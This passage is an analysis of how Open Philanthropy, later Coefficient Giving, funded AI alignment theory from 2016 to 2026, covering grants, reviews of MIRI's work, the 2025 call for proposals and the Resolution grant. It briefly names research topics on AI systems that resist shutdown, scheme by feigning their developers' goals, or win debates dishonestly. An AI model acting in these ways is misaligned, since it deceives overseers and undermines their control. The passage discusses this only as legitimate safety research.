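Open Philanthropy also funded programmes that train researchers or pass money on, and some of that funding supported theory. Much of this spending is listed under a separate heading for capacity building, so a count of AI grants does not include it.

By far the largest recipient was MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which gives promising researchers mentors, seminars and contact with the safety community in Berkeley. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* lists a May 2025 award of $23.6 million over two years. Earlier support includes four grants totalling $5.1 million in 2022 and two later Open Philanthropy grants totalling $3.4 million. Despite the word "theory" in its name, MATS covers alignment, interpretability and governance, and the grant descriptions don't divide the money among them.

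PIBBSS is smaller but closer to theory. Its summer fellows look for parallels between intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems. *Apply to the PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship* lists John Wentworth and Abram Demski, who both work on agent foundations, among the mentors. Open Philanthropy gave the fellowship $239,000 in March 2023, and Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* records three more grants totalling $1.7 million in April 2025.

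In February 2022, Open Philanthropy also made two grants totalling $7.8 million over two years for regranting by the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund. The stated aim was to improve effective altruist projects' access to talent, capital and knowledge, with no mention of theory. Grants through the indirect routes total about $46.8 million, including the other $5.0 million in grants to EA Funds.

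Nobody has published how much of this money supported theory. If a tenth did, that would be $4.7 million, about as much as all the clear direct grants since 2020. If about a fifth did, direct and indirect support since 2020 would together match what MIRI received from 2016 to 2020. The table shows how much the total depends on which grants are counted as support for theory.

| What counts as support for theory | 2016–2020 | 2021–2025 |
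|---|---|---|
| Direct grants for agent foundations | Up to $14.6 million | $0.1 million |
| Direct grants for all theory, clear cases | $14.6 million | $4.8 million |
| Direct grants for all theory, with doubtful cases | $14.6 million | $6.3 million |
| Clear cases plus a tenth of the indirect money | Not estimated | $9.5 million |

Open Philanthropy directly funded almost no agent foundations work after 2020. The only clear direct grant is the $75,000 listed in Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards — Shutdown Problem Contest*, and even that is debatable, because contestants could propose training methods as well as designs. The shutdown problem is how to build a capable system that won't resist being switched off. Direct funding for theory as a whole fell by about two-thirds between the two periods, while the funder's technical budget grew to many times what it had spent on MIRI in any year.

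Indirect money is also a poor substitute for a research grant. A fellowship can give someone a few months to start on a theoretical question, but then they need a salary. If Open Philanthropy trains theorists and doesn't fund them afterwards, more people will apply to the LTFF and other small funders. Under the comparative advantage explanation, this division of labour is acceptable as long as the small funders can afford it.

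### What the database leaves out

A grants database lists only approvals, so it doesn't show how many proposals a funder rejected. A funder that approved two of 100 theory proposals would show the same number of theory grants as one that received only two and approved both. The first might have been sceptical of the work or poorly equipped to judge it, while the second might have funded more if it had advertised.

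Some theorists never wrote proposals because of what the funder did. At one stage the technical team had too little time to offer an application form, so theorists it didn't know had no obvious way to apply. Others may have seen hardly any theory among the past grants and decided not to apply.

Open Philanthropy's public list of approvals is also incomplete. It includes a run of 25 AI grants from late 2024 to mid-2025, worth about $29.6 million in total. The Timaeus and Aaronson grants make up 11 per cent of that total but 2 per cent of the full technical budget for 2025, mostly because so much of the year's spending isn't on the list. A colleague who commented on *three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* credited Mendel with funding "dozens of projects by capable researchers" in theory and interpretability. Some of those must be later grants or unlisted ones, so the total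 for theory in 2025 is probably too low.

Five of the 25 grants on the same list are for less than $80,000, including $18,548 for a dashboard on AI's biological capabilities. This is some evidence against the idea that small grants took too much staff time. But four of the five went to organisations that had other grants from Open Philanthropy, and a top-up for a familiar grantee takes much less investigation than a first grant to an unknown theorist.

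Other details are missing because descriptions are brief or entries were later changed. The April 2022 list of recipients gives only a combined total, so an outsider can't tell how much each person received or whether any of the money paid for theory. In November 2019, Open Philanthropy added money to MIRI's grant from that year and replaced the original figure with the new one, so the entry no longer shows how much the committee first awarded.

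## The funder's written judgements of theory

Open Philanthropy explained its doubts about agent foundations at length in 2016 and 2017. It then published very little about alignment theory until February 2025, when it invited some kinds of theory and discouraged others. The early documents are good evidence that it had considered its doubts carefully, but they cover only agent foundations. When it expressed doubts in 2025, it also admitted that its staff might not be able to judge the work.

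### The 2016 review of MIRI's papers

Before making its first grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy reviewed five results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered among its best. It had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an extra researcher would contribute.

Four of the five results dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty because it assumes a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. An ideal reasoner would therefore give a probability of 0 or 1 that some very distant digit of pi is a 7, while a reasoner without time to compute the digit should say about one in ten. MIRI wanted rules for making such guesses well. The fifth, a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, dealt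 with how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, the last two of whom later helped found the AI company Anthropic. Two of the four advisers reviewed each of the first four results, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. No outsider reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

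They concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research they might fund. The advisers largely agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if people used deep learning to build transformative AI within 20 years. Reviewers found most of the results technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, whose outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have done the work. Open Philanthropy compared the combined output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

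Open Philanthropy called its view of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought a version of the research could be very valuable. Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic. That may mean the others would have been more optimistic if they had understood the work better, although people who spend years on a subject can also become attached to it.

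MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than the reviewers had time for. If MIRI was right, the lukewarm reviews were about equally likely either way, so in Fairfield and Charman's terms the likelihood ratio is close to one. The prediction does less to undermine the advisers' doubts about relevance, because those doubts didn't depend on how impressive each proof was.

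Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but settled on a single grant of $500,000. It said it funded MIRI partly because few people were clearly qualified to assess the research, so its own assessment might be wrong. It also said that few people worked full-time on AI risk, and that it wanted some of them to study how standard approaches could fail. But it said it was unlikely to keep renewing the grant beyond two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

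The review covered only MIRI's agent foundations work. MIRI had just announced a second agenda, on machine learning, and Open Philanthropy thought it might rate that work more highly. One would expect this from a funder whose objection to agent foundations was about its relevance.

### Dewey's four credences

In 2017 Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety work, published an essay on what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". The term covers most of agent foundations, including logical uncertainty, the problem of trusting a smarter successor, and decision theory for agents that face copies of themselves. Dewey wrote in his own name, and colleagues and advisers had disagreed with parts of a draft. He thought it very likely that some of the essay would turn out to be wrong.

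He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for the research, and eventually settled for a simple one. It held that advanced AI will have huge effects, and that past some point people may be unable to intervene. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how such a system should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic, so they should work out the account first. Dewey agreed with much of this, including that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, but he doubted that MIRI's research would produce an account that engineers could use.

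Dewey put the probability that the theory would apply to early advanced AI at about 25 per cent. His main reason was that he knew of no case in which someone had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest existing theory was AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes, gives more weight to the simpler ones and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that it inspired them, but he considered that a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI was promising.

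Engineers would also have to approximate any such ideal, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Someone might correctly describe a neural network as a rough version of ideal induction and still learn nothing about how it would fail. Much of Dewey's 25 per cent came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't resemble the machine learning of 2017.

He also thought the theory's limited support among AI researchers counted against it. He considered whether MIRI's unusual writing and its position outside academia had put them off. He thought something similar had happened in philosophy, where MIRI's work on decision theory had few advocates even though he believed it was a significant advance. But a few philosophers had seriously evaluated that work and rated it highly, and he knew of no AI researchers who had done the same for the rest of the theory.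 AI researchers had also taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as how to build systems that accept correction, so they weren't ignoring everything MIRI did.

He wrote that his advisers' opinion was probably the biggest single piece of evidence on this point. He was relying on the same advisers as in 2016, so his essay and the earlier review shouldn't count as two independent judgements.

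Given both doubts, Dewey gave about a 20 per cent chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help if people did relatively little other alignment research. He expected them to do plenty, so he also compared the theory with its alternatives. He was about 75 per cent confident that other research looked more promising, especially an approach he called learning to reason from humans, which drew heavily on Christiano's writing.

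In that approach, developers train a system to reason in steps that match human examples or that people approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed. The developers could also train the system to act cautiously and consult people in unfamiliar situations. Dewey thought this would fit current AI research well and wouldn't require anyone to foresee and formally solve every reasoning problem. He called his arguments for it "pretty loose".

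This comparison lowered Dewey's estimate of the chance that agent foundations would be very helpful to about 10 per cent, which he considered the number that mattered for funding. He didn't show the arithmetic, but the figures are consistent with treating the two judgements as independent. In the 25 per cent of cases where the alternative isn't better, the theory keeps its full 20 per cent chance of helping, which contributes 5 percentage points. The other 5 points must come from the 75 per cent of cases where the alternative is better, so the theory's chance of helping in those cases is 5 ÷ 75, or about 7 per cent. Dewey thought the theory could still help in such cases if, for example, logical uncertainty turned out to be necessary for making learned reasoning reliable, but he considered this unlikely.

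### Why a 10 per cent chance was worth some money

Ten per cent was enough to make Dewey "excited to support at least some" of the work. Other researchers and funders were likely to neglect it, so Open Philanthropy's money could make a large difference if the theory proved important. MIRI could also expand with more money, whereas most technical safety work also required a good deal of Open Philanthropy's staff time.

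Neglect can outweigh a low chance of success, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a popular line of research has a 50 per cent chance of helping and a 90 per cent chance of being funded by others anyway. A grant makes a difference only if the research helps and nobody else would have funded it, and the chance of that is 5 per cent. If the costs and benefits are the same, Open Philanthropy would do better to fund research that has a 10 per cent chance of helping and that nobody else would fund.

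Dewey was more enthusiastic about other technical work, mainly because it did more to build the field. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants at the time to come from getting more people to understand both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. Agent foundations attracted few AI researchers, so it did little to help with this. This reason would apply even if the theory were correct and useful, but it should matter less once many machine learning researchers are working on safety.

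He wanted agent foundations to have enough support to keep testing whether it applied to advanced AI and to let other researchers encounter it. MIRI's size in 2017 seemed about right to him, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. He thought attempts to apply complete axiomatic theories to current AI systems were most likely to raise his confidence in agent foundations, which would also look more useful if learning from humans had serious problems.

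The essay is therefore a clear example of considered scepticism, because Dewey gives reasons, probabilities and conditions for revising them. But he was arguing for a small, steady programme, and someone who accepted all his numbers would have kept funding one.

### Soares's reply

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, thought Dewey had summarised the case for the research decently, but he changed the claim about mistakes. MIRI worried about early choices that look minor and later make a system very hard to align. It didn't expect any small bug to cause a catastrophe, and it thought a badly flawed design would most likely fail to work. Soares's example of an early choice of this kind came from the C programming language, whose designers decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That choice was still a major source of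 security flaws more than four decades later.

Soares also disagreed about what counts as a precedent. He thought AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used. He preferred to compare MIRI's work with the basic theory of Bayes, Turing and Shannon, which helped people see which formal tools suited a problem and whether they were making progress. Machine learning researchers still use Bayesian arguments to justify their methods, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way.

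Dewey had already granted that basic science has an outstanding record, and had himself mentioned Turing. The examples in Soares's reply show that theory can help people build AI, but Soares chose them after they had succeeded, so a funder can't use them to estimate how often a theory at MIRI's stage becomes useful.

Dewey then asked which kinds of failure the research would prevent. MIRI answered that there usually isn't a simple link between one open problem and one failure. For instance, a better understanding of how a system reasons about what would happen if it acted differently might help developers deal with deception, unstable goals and several other problems. That may well be true of basic research, but it leaves a grantmaker with few ways to check progress, because the research need not make any particular failure easier to prevent until the theory is finished.

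### A favourable review and the 2017 grant

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a larger grant of $1.25 million a year, close to the yearly amount it had declined to give in 2016. It said the decision was largely due to a very positive review of logical induction, the result that no outsider had reviewed the year before.

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a betting market on mathematical statements. A ticket for "this digit is a 7" pays one dollar if the statement is proved true, so a price of ten cents corresponds to a probability of one in ten. MIRI's researchers showed how to set the prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices kept being wrong in a pattern that such a trader could spot, the trader could exploit it, so these patterns have to disappear over time.

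Open Philanthropy didn't name the reviewer, but described a machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety and whom others in the field generally considered outstanding. It had not previously found anyone similarly qualified who was as excited about MIRI's research. Its advisers' views still left it sceptical on balance, but it now thought there was a much more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement.

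Open Philanthropy changed its policy in response to good new evidence, as we would expect if its earlier reluctance came from considered scepticism. But Dewey and Christiano had already seen a presentation of logical induction during the 2016 review. The difference was that Open Philanthropy had since found a qualified person who admired it. If one reviewer could help more than double MIRI's annual support, the earlier reluctance probably also came partly from a shortage of people able to judge the work.

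### Little explanation from 2018 to 2024

Open Philanthropy appears to have published no general policy on alignment theory between 2018 and 2024. When it funded MIRI again in 2019 and 2020, it referred readers to its earlier write-ups for the pros and cons. It came closest to stating a policy in 2021, when it called for alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems.

Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead, who ran the call, published a draft for comment that summer. They wrote in *Provide feedback on Open Philanthropy’s AI alignment RFP* (2021) that they were unlikely to add or remove research directions at that stage. One reader asked whether a future call might cover research that applied equally well to AI systems not based on deep learning, and thought that a lot of useful work of this kind lacked funding. Nobody replied that such work was unpromising, and the reader was told that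 the call was an experiment and that Open Philanthropy would be open to including such directions and welcomed suggestions.

The final version appeared on 28 October 2021, according to Bergal's post, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021). It had four directions, none of them for theory: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI. In Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, Bergal and Beckstead explained that they were focusing on scenarios in which people build advanced AI from large neural networks.

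That explains why agent foundations was missing, but not why theory of deep learning was. In a footnote, Bergal and Beckstead mentioned that someone might use a system's internals or training setup to argue that its goals would stay acceptable as it became more capable. A theorist of deep learning could try to make that argument. They described it as another potential approach and gave no reason to doubt it, but they didn't ask for it.

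The choice of directions fits Dewey's reasoning fairly well. Improving human feedback is close to the approach he preferred, and Beckstead had been the main investigator for the 2016 MIRI grant, so he knew the case against agent foundations. The call also left some room for theorists. Open Philanthropy listed Surya Ganguli of Stanford, much of whose research is on the mathematical theory of neural networks, among the successful interpretability applicants.

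Individual staff members also compared theory with experiment. In March 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, argued for trying to get the best possible help from existing models on tasks where they might outperform the people supervising them, such as giving health advice. She thought this had advantages over purely conceptual research, because engineers usually make progress by building and improving prototypes, and because practice on current models might expose serious problems while the models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe. She was speaking for herself, and said Open Philanthropy was very uncertain whether to prioritise such work. Her argument is a good reason to fund more experiments, but someone could accept it and still think theory deserved more money than it was getting.

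By October 2023 Cotra was leading the technical programme. Her *New roles on my team* (2023) describes the programme as "pretty close to a fresh slate" after several changes of leader and strategic direction. Dewey and Beckstead had both left in 2021. Most of the unanswered strategic questions she listed were about experiments. One was whether assistance games, a theory in which a machine is uncertain about what people want and learns it from them, could inspire empirical research on language models. But she was also advertising for a specialist in one subfield of safety research and gave alignment theory as one of two examples, which suggests that the funder had not firmly decided against theory.

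Cotra gave a more direct reason for favouring experiments in *AMA* (2023), a question-and-answer session with Open Philanthropy staff. She expected well over half the value of the projects funded that year to come from evidence that models had dangerous capabilities and from demonstrations of misalignment. Such evidence can influence policy as well as research, and it requires tests on real models. A funder with this strategy might never fund theory, even if it didn't have a low opinion of theory.

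Some outsiders assumed that Open Philanthropy had a low opinion of alignment theory. One independent researcher, whose view of alignment was close to MIRI's, commented on Cotra's recruitment post that applying felt hopeless because Cotra and Open Philanthropy's leaders were unlikely to share that view.

### If nobody revisited the 2017 reasoning

Dewey's 2017 essay is the fullest public explanation of Open Philanthropy's doubts about theory, but it is about agent foundations and doesn't explain why the organisation made so few grants for theory of deep learning in 2023 and 2024. ARC and Timaeus didn't exist in 2017, and Dewey's main complaint, that axioms for ideal reasoning don't fit real networks, doesn't apply to a theory that starts from those networks.

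It also does not justify nearly ending direct grants for agent foundations after MIRI's last one, since Dewey recommended continued support. Someone could reach that policy by updating his argument. His 25 per cent should have fallen as deep learning came to seem the likely route to advanced AI. Smaller funders were also paying for agent foundations, so Open Philanthropy could expect its own grants to make less difference. On the other hand, his concern about attracting machine learning researchers had become less pressing as more of them entered the field.

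Staff may have worked through these points in internal memos between 2018 and 2024, in which case their scepticism was considered, but they don't seem to have published the result. If they didn't work through them, the organisation kept its policy after the people who had reasons for it had left. New staff would then have inherited a portfolio with little theory and few contacts who worked on it, and would have overlooked theory without having assessed it themselves. The public documents don't show which happened.

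### The 2025 call for proposals

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research. It marked eight as favourites and warned that it would set a high bar in three others. The table shows which areas could suit theorists.

| Area | Status | What Open Philanthropy wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating rare misbehaviour | Favourite | Preferably, tests in settings where ordinary sampling can check the estimate |
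| Theory of inductive biases | Welcome | Realistic assumptions, and checks that real networks don't commonly violate the claims |
| Foundations of agency | High bar | Deep knowledge of earlier work, a strong record in philosophically difficult subjects and, preferably, links to experiments |
| New agendas for aligning superintelligence | High bar | A record of progress where feedback is limited, and a strong case that the central problems are tractable |

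Rare misbehaviour suits theoretical work because testers can easily miss it. If a model does something terrible once in a billion uses, a million random tests have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding nothing, yet ten billion uses will produce about ten cases. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC studied how to estimate such probabilities from what happens inside the network. One method fits a simple probability distribution to the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs, then calculates how much of it would produce the bad output. In the *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the 21 areas, Open Philanthropy staff asked for work that built on this research and called it a favourite topic for people with strong theoretical backgrounds.

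*Inductive biases* are the tendencies that lead training to one solution over another when both fit the data, as with the network that could learn to recognise either cows or grass. Open Philanthropy suggested studying how real training departs from the ideal learner of singular learning theory. It also wanted to know how likely training is to produce a system that schemes by pretending to share its developers' goals. Applicants who wanted to explain why neural networks generalise so well had to address the no-free-lunch theorem. No learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems, so a good explanation must include something about the real-world data on which these networks succeed.

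Staff wrote that it made more sense to use experiments than theory for any question about current language models that experiments could answer. They wanted theory for questions that experiments alone can't settle, such as whether any possible input would make a model behave badly. They expected such questions to become more important as AI systems became more capable and people had more reason to distrust the systems' answers.

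Open Philanthropy was even more positive about theory for systems much more capable than people. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), the main document of the call, it wrote that making such systems safe seemed to require "a more principled theory of the behavior of our AI systems". It acknowledged that fundamental research can take decades to become useful, but said it might still arrive in time because AI might take many years to become dangerously capable, society might slow its development, or AI assistants might speed up the research. Anyone who rejects theory as too slow would have to answer these points.

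Staff also said they had favoured areas their evaluators knew and hadn't meant the list to show which research mattered most. A topic's absence is therefore weak evidence that anyone had considered and rejected it.

### A notice that fits two explanations

Open Philanthropy warned applicants about research on the nature of agency, the part of the call closest to agent foundations. Staff wrote that the topic was promising in the abstract but had historically had an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". They added that "we may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals", and advised applicants with another option to choose a different area.

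The remark about tractability expresses scepticism, since it implies that good people had tried and achieved too little. The remark about expertise points to limited capacity. Both seem to have mattered, because a funder confident in its scepticism would not have needed to mention expertise, and one that lacked only expertise would have had no reason to complain about tractability.

Each problem also makes the other worse. Imagine 100 proposals, of which 10 are useful. A funder that can't tell them apart must make ten grants, on average, for each useful project. If it hires an expert who approves 8 of the 10 useful proposals and 9 of the 90 others, it makes 17 grants and gets 8 useful projects, or about two grants for each. If 60 of the 100 proposals were useful, the same skill would only reduce the number of grants per useful project from 1.7 to 1.1. The numbers are invented, but they show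 that expertise is worth most in a field where most proposals are poor. A funder without that expertise can sensibly avoid such a field even if it believes some of the work is excellent.

Staff used almost exactly the same sentences about designing more transparent AI models, which is largely engineering, so the wording of the notice is not evidence of a judgement specific to agency. Elsewhere in the guide they criticised agency research more specifically, calling progress in understanding agency "extremely difficult and divorced from real-world AI systems", though they attributed this partly to the research being about powerful systems that don't exist yet.

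In the notice on new agendas for superintelligence, staff said the topic had failed to make clear progress, especially towards methods that could compete with current language models on the amount of computing they need. They again admitted that they might be unable to recognise a good proposal.

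## What changed as the grantmaking team grew

In late 2024 Open Philanthropy hired a grantmaker with a background in mathematical theory. Its technical team tripled within a year, and in 2026, under its new name, it gave a theory-centred organisation eight times as much as all its grants of the previous decade that were clearly for theory combined. This is about the order of events we would expect if a shortage of qualified staff had limited its theory funding. But publicly recorded theory grants grew at about the same pace in 2025 as the rest of the technical budget, and by 2026 so much else had changed that the hire is only one of several possible causes of that year's increase.

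### A shortage that the funder admitted

Favaloro described the shortage in reply to a forum post whose author guessed that Open Philanthropy had perhaps one full-time grantmaker for technical AI safety. He agreed that for the past year or two the work had been "too bottlenecked by our grantmaking capacity", partly because the organisation had struggled to hire people with technical knowledge. He had already hired some junior grantmakers for his new team. His comment probably dates from the second half of 2024, since he expected to publish an open call within a few months and it came out in February 2025.

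He said in the same comment that few excellent projects were ready to start. Even with few projects ready, more grantmakers could help, because a project is often ready only after somebody has helped to shape it. Mendel, who joined Favaloro's team, later said he spent most of his time on getting better proposals: writing calls for proposals, pitching research ideas to promising people and encouraging applicants to make more ambitious plans. One or two technical grantmakers can't do much of this.

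Coefficient Giving's chief executive admits in a letter that many of the most important grantees didn't look important at the start. In 2019, for example, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a side project by some students who thought there should be a summer programme for future alignment researchers. The project became MATS, which received $23.6 million in 2025.

### After a theorist joined

Mendel arrived in November 2024 from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. He has said he used to spend most of his time on "wacky theory math ideas". When Open Philanthropy offered him the job, it told him it had no other candidates left to ask if he refused.

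This makes the comparison before and after his arrival more useful. If Open Philanthropy's leaders had decided to support theory and then looked for a theorist, any rise in theory grants might have come from their decision rather than his expertise. But Open Philanthropy would otherwise have hired nobody, so it probably wasn't choosing him to carry out a plan for theory. Some interest did exist beforehand, since Cotra had named alignment theory as a possible specialism when recruiting in 2023.

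A year later, Mendel reported that grants had roughly tripled and that the team had also tripled, to just three investigators. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises places for trainee grantmakers on the team, puts the 2025 total above $150 million. Mendel thought the grants were about as good per dollar as before, with three times as many excellent ones and three times as many marginal ones. If so, good projects must have gone unfunded in 2024 for lack of staff. But he was judging his own team's choices, and few of the new grants had had time to show results.

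A fellow grantmaker, commenting on Mendel's account, thought Open Philanthropy would have made fewer and less effective grants in interpretability and theory without Mendel, because the colleague knew those areas much less well. New grantmakers tended to start work in whole areas that the team had been neglecting, and the colleague suspected there were more areas of similar size that nobody had yet taken on.

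The colleague was describing a shortage of expertise more than of time. The colleague was supporting a recruitment drive, but grantmakers don't usually admit publicly to knowing little about a field, and the claim is specific enough to take seriously. It is less informative about amounts, because the colleague combined theory with interpretability, which is mostly experimental, and neither of them said what share of the total went to theory.

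A rough check of the public record gives no sign that theory funding grew faster than other technical funding in 2025, Mendel's first full year. Open Philanthropy's two listed theory grants that year, to Timaeus and to Aaronson's group, total nearly five times what it had been spending on theory each year in 2023 and most of 2024. Its technical budget grew about three and a half times between 2024 and 2025. But the grant to Aaronson's group covers three years, and spreading it over that term reduces theory's growth to about threefold, slightly less than the budget's. The list of grants is incomplete, and another $3 million in unlisted theory grants would be enough to change this conclusion.

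The dates fit the capacity explanation better than the amounts do. The Timaeus grant came about two months after Mendel started, and the call inviting theory came about three months after. Two months is a short time to find, investigate and approve a $1.6 million grant, so a colleague may have begun work on it before he arrived.

### Still short of staff in 2026

When Coefficient Giving recruited again in May 2026, it expected to distribute about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money for AI work that year. It told applicants that a new grantmaker would probably grant more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. It said that when it hired one person fewer than planned, the money that person would have granted usually sat in an account for another year. It had to extend the application deadline because too few people had applied.

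A reader who had sometimes been an SFF recommender found this puzzling. SFF borrows people from the field for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. The reader asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if this works.

A manager at Coefficient Giving explained why a good organisation might still be short of money. It might be waiting to be investigated, or have received a grant too recently for staff to look again. It might want money from other donors so that it doesn't depend on one. Or it might be able to use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. The manager added that most of the new staff time would go into working out what a field lacked and finding a founder to supply it. That takes much longer than responding to applications, which the manager believed was how SFF made nearly all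 its grants.

Coefficient Giving had also closed a call for proposals to free staff for this search, although it would have preferred to do both. The shortage resulted partly from how it used its staff. In the months one grantmaker spends creating a new organisation, another could read dozens of applications and fund the best. A theorist with a modest proposal is turned away whether the funder lacks staff who can read it or has assigned them to more valuable work, but only the second reason is a judgement about comparative advantage.

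Even after hiring more staff, Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 that staff time was still the main limit on its impact. Its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building had grown from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on course to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million. A funder whose money and ambitions grow this fast can be short of staff however many people it hires. Its 2026 statement is therefore poor evidence about whether a staff shortage explains its choices in 2023, when it was giving far less.

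### The Resolution grant

In June 2026 researchers from Timaeus and from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute launched a non-profit called Sequent, which they soon renamed Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads it. He had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where he helped develop the training of language models on human judgements of their answers. His co-founders include Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on singular learning theory at Timaeus. Resolution planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, in Berkeley, London and Melbourne.

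The founders wanted reasons to trust a superintelligent system before anyone trains it. They think AI companies mostly fix failures as they appear, without a way to know when the fixes will stop working. Resolution is looking for two kinds of principled reason. One is a better scientific understanding of how networks learn, which could help developers decide when and how to intervene in training. The other is an *asymptotic guarantee*, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerably low level if developers train for long enough on enough data. Researchers have such proofs for some simpler learning methods but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to produce one for them. It plans to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, then use experiments to bring real training closer to those assumptions.

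Resolution announced that Coefficient Giving had granted it $108 million, with another $52 million depending on how well hiring went and how much computing it needed. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation. The founders had hoped to raise between $100 million and $150 million at first, so the full amount would exceed their highest target. Coefficient Giving is the only initial funder. The money will pay for researchers, at salaries well above non-profit norms, and for computing, though not for training large models. A small part is for regranting to alignment researchers elsewhere and to shared services for the field.

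The full sum is about a hundred times what Open Philanthropy gave in January 2025 to Timaeus, whose researchers helped found Resolution. But only part of it is for theory, because Resolution also plans to hire engineers and experimenters. It hasn't published how it will divide the budget among them.

### Why the founders wanted theory now

Irving explained the case for theory in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast. Nobody can yet experiment on a superintelligent system, so researchers need a substitute. AI companies use the most capable models they have. Others design small experiments to reproduce a problem they expect to meet later. A third option is to write a mathematical model of a superintelligent system and work out whether a safety method would succeed on it.

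One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that the honest side will find it easier to win. Current models lose accuracy after a few exchanges, so experiments on them can't show how a debate of a hundred exchanges would go between much more capable systems. A theorist can study such a debate by assuming that the debaters are that capable.

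But an experiment exposed one of the worst problems with debate. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people argue about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Dishonest debaters discovered they could win with a long, complicated argument whose flaw neither side could find. If the honest debater said there must be a mistake somewhere, the other would reply that anyone who knew of a mistake could point to it. Irving said this problem is easy to describe in a mathematical model, and that nobody has a good solution. The example supports combining theory and experiment, as Resolution proposes, more than it supports theory alone.

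Above all, the founders argued that AI had become useful for theory. Coding agents had improved quickly since late 2025, so they could run many experiments with little help. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known open problem in geometry. That summer, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, an OpenAI model proved the Cycle Double Cover conjecture, which had been open for 50 years, and another AI model then disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which hundreds of mathematicians had worked on without success.

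When AI can produce ideas easily, the hard part is telling real progress from apparent progress. The founders think theory helps because proofs and experiments catch different mistakes, and they wrote that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose AI systems generate 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good, and an experiment passes nine-tenths of the good ideas and one-tenth of the bad. About 9 good ideas and 99 bad ones survive, so about one in twelve survivors is good. If a theoretical check is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, applying it to the survivors leaves about 8 good ideas and 10 bad ones. The gain shrinks if the two checks tend to fail on the same ideas, which is likely when the same AI system carries out both.

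The founders admitted they weren't confident automation would work in time. Choosing which theorem to prove takes judgement that the best human researchers had and AI systems still lacked. They also conceded that no existing theory non-profit had changed how companies train their largest models. Their case rested more on theory becoming quicker and easier to check, and on the benefits of scale, than on theory's past successes.

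In *Import AI 461*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark welcomed the new organisation. He thought independence would help it raise the alarm if it saw AI companies doing something dangerous. His support carries some weight because the organisation's founders had criticised companies like his for relying too heavily on experiments.

### What Coefficient Giving said about its reasons

Coefficient Giving has published only a short explanation of the grant. In its September 2026 update, it said it wanted to "bet big from the start" where it had high conviction, and described Resolution as a new organisation under Irving that was expanding "rigorous alignment research". It didn't say whether its opinion of alignment theory had changed. More than half of the grants above $20 million that it had ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks were from that year, including some for experimental and forecasting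 work. Mendel and Matt MacDermott recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an experimental group, and Epoch AI received $68 million over three years to study trends in AI.

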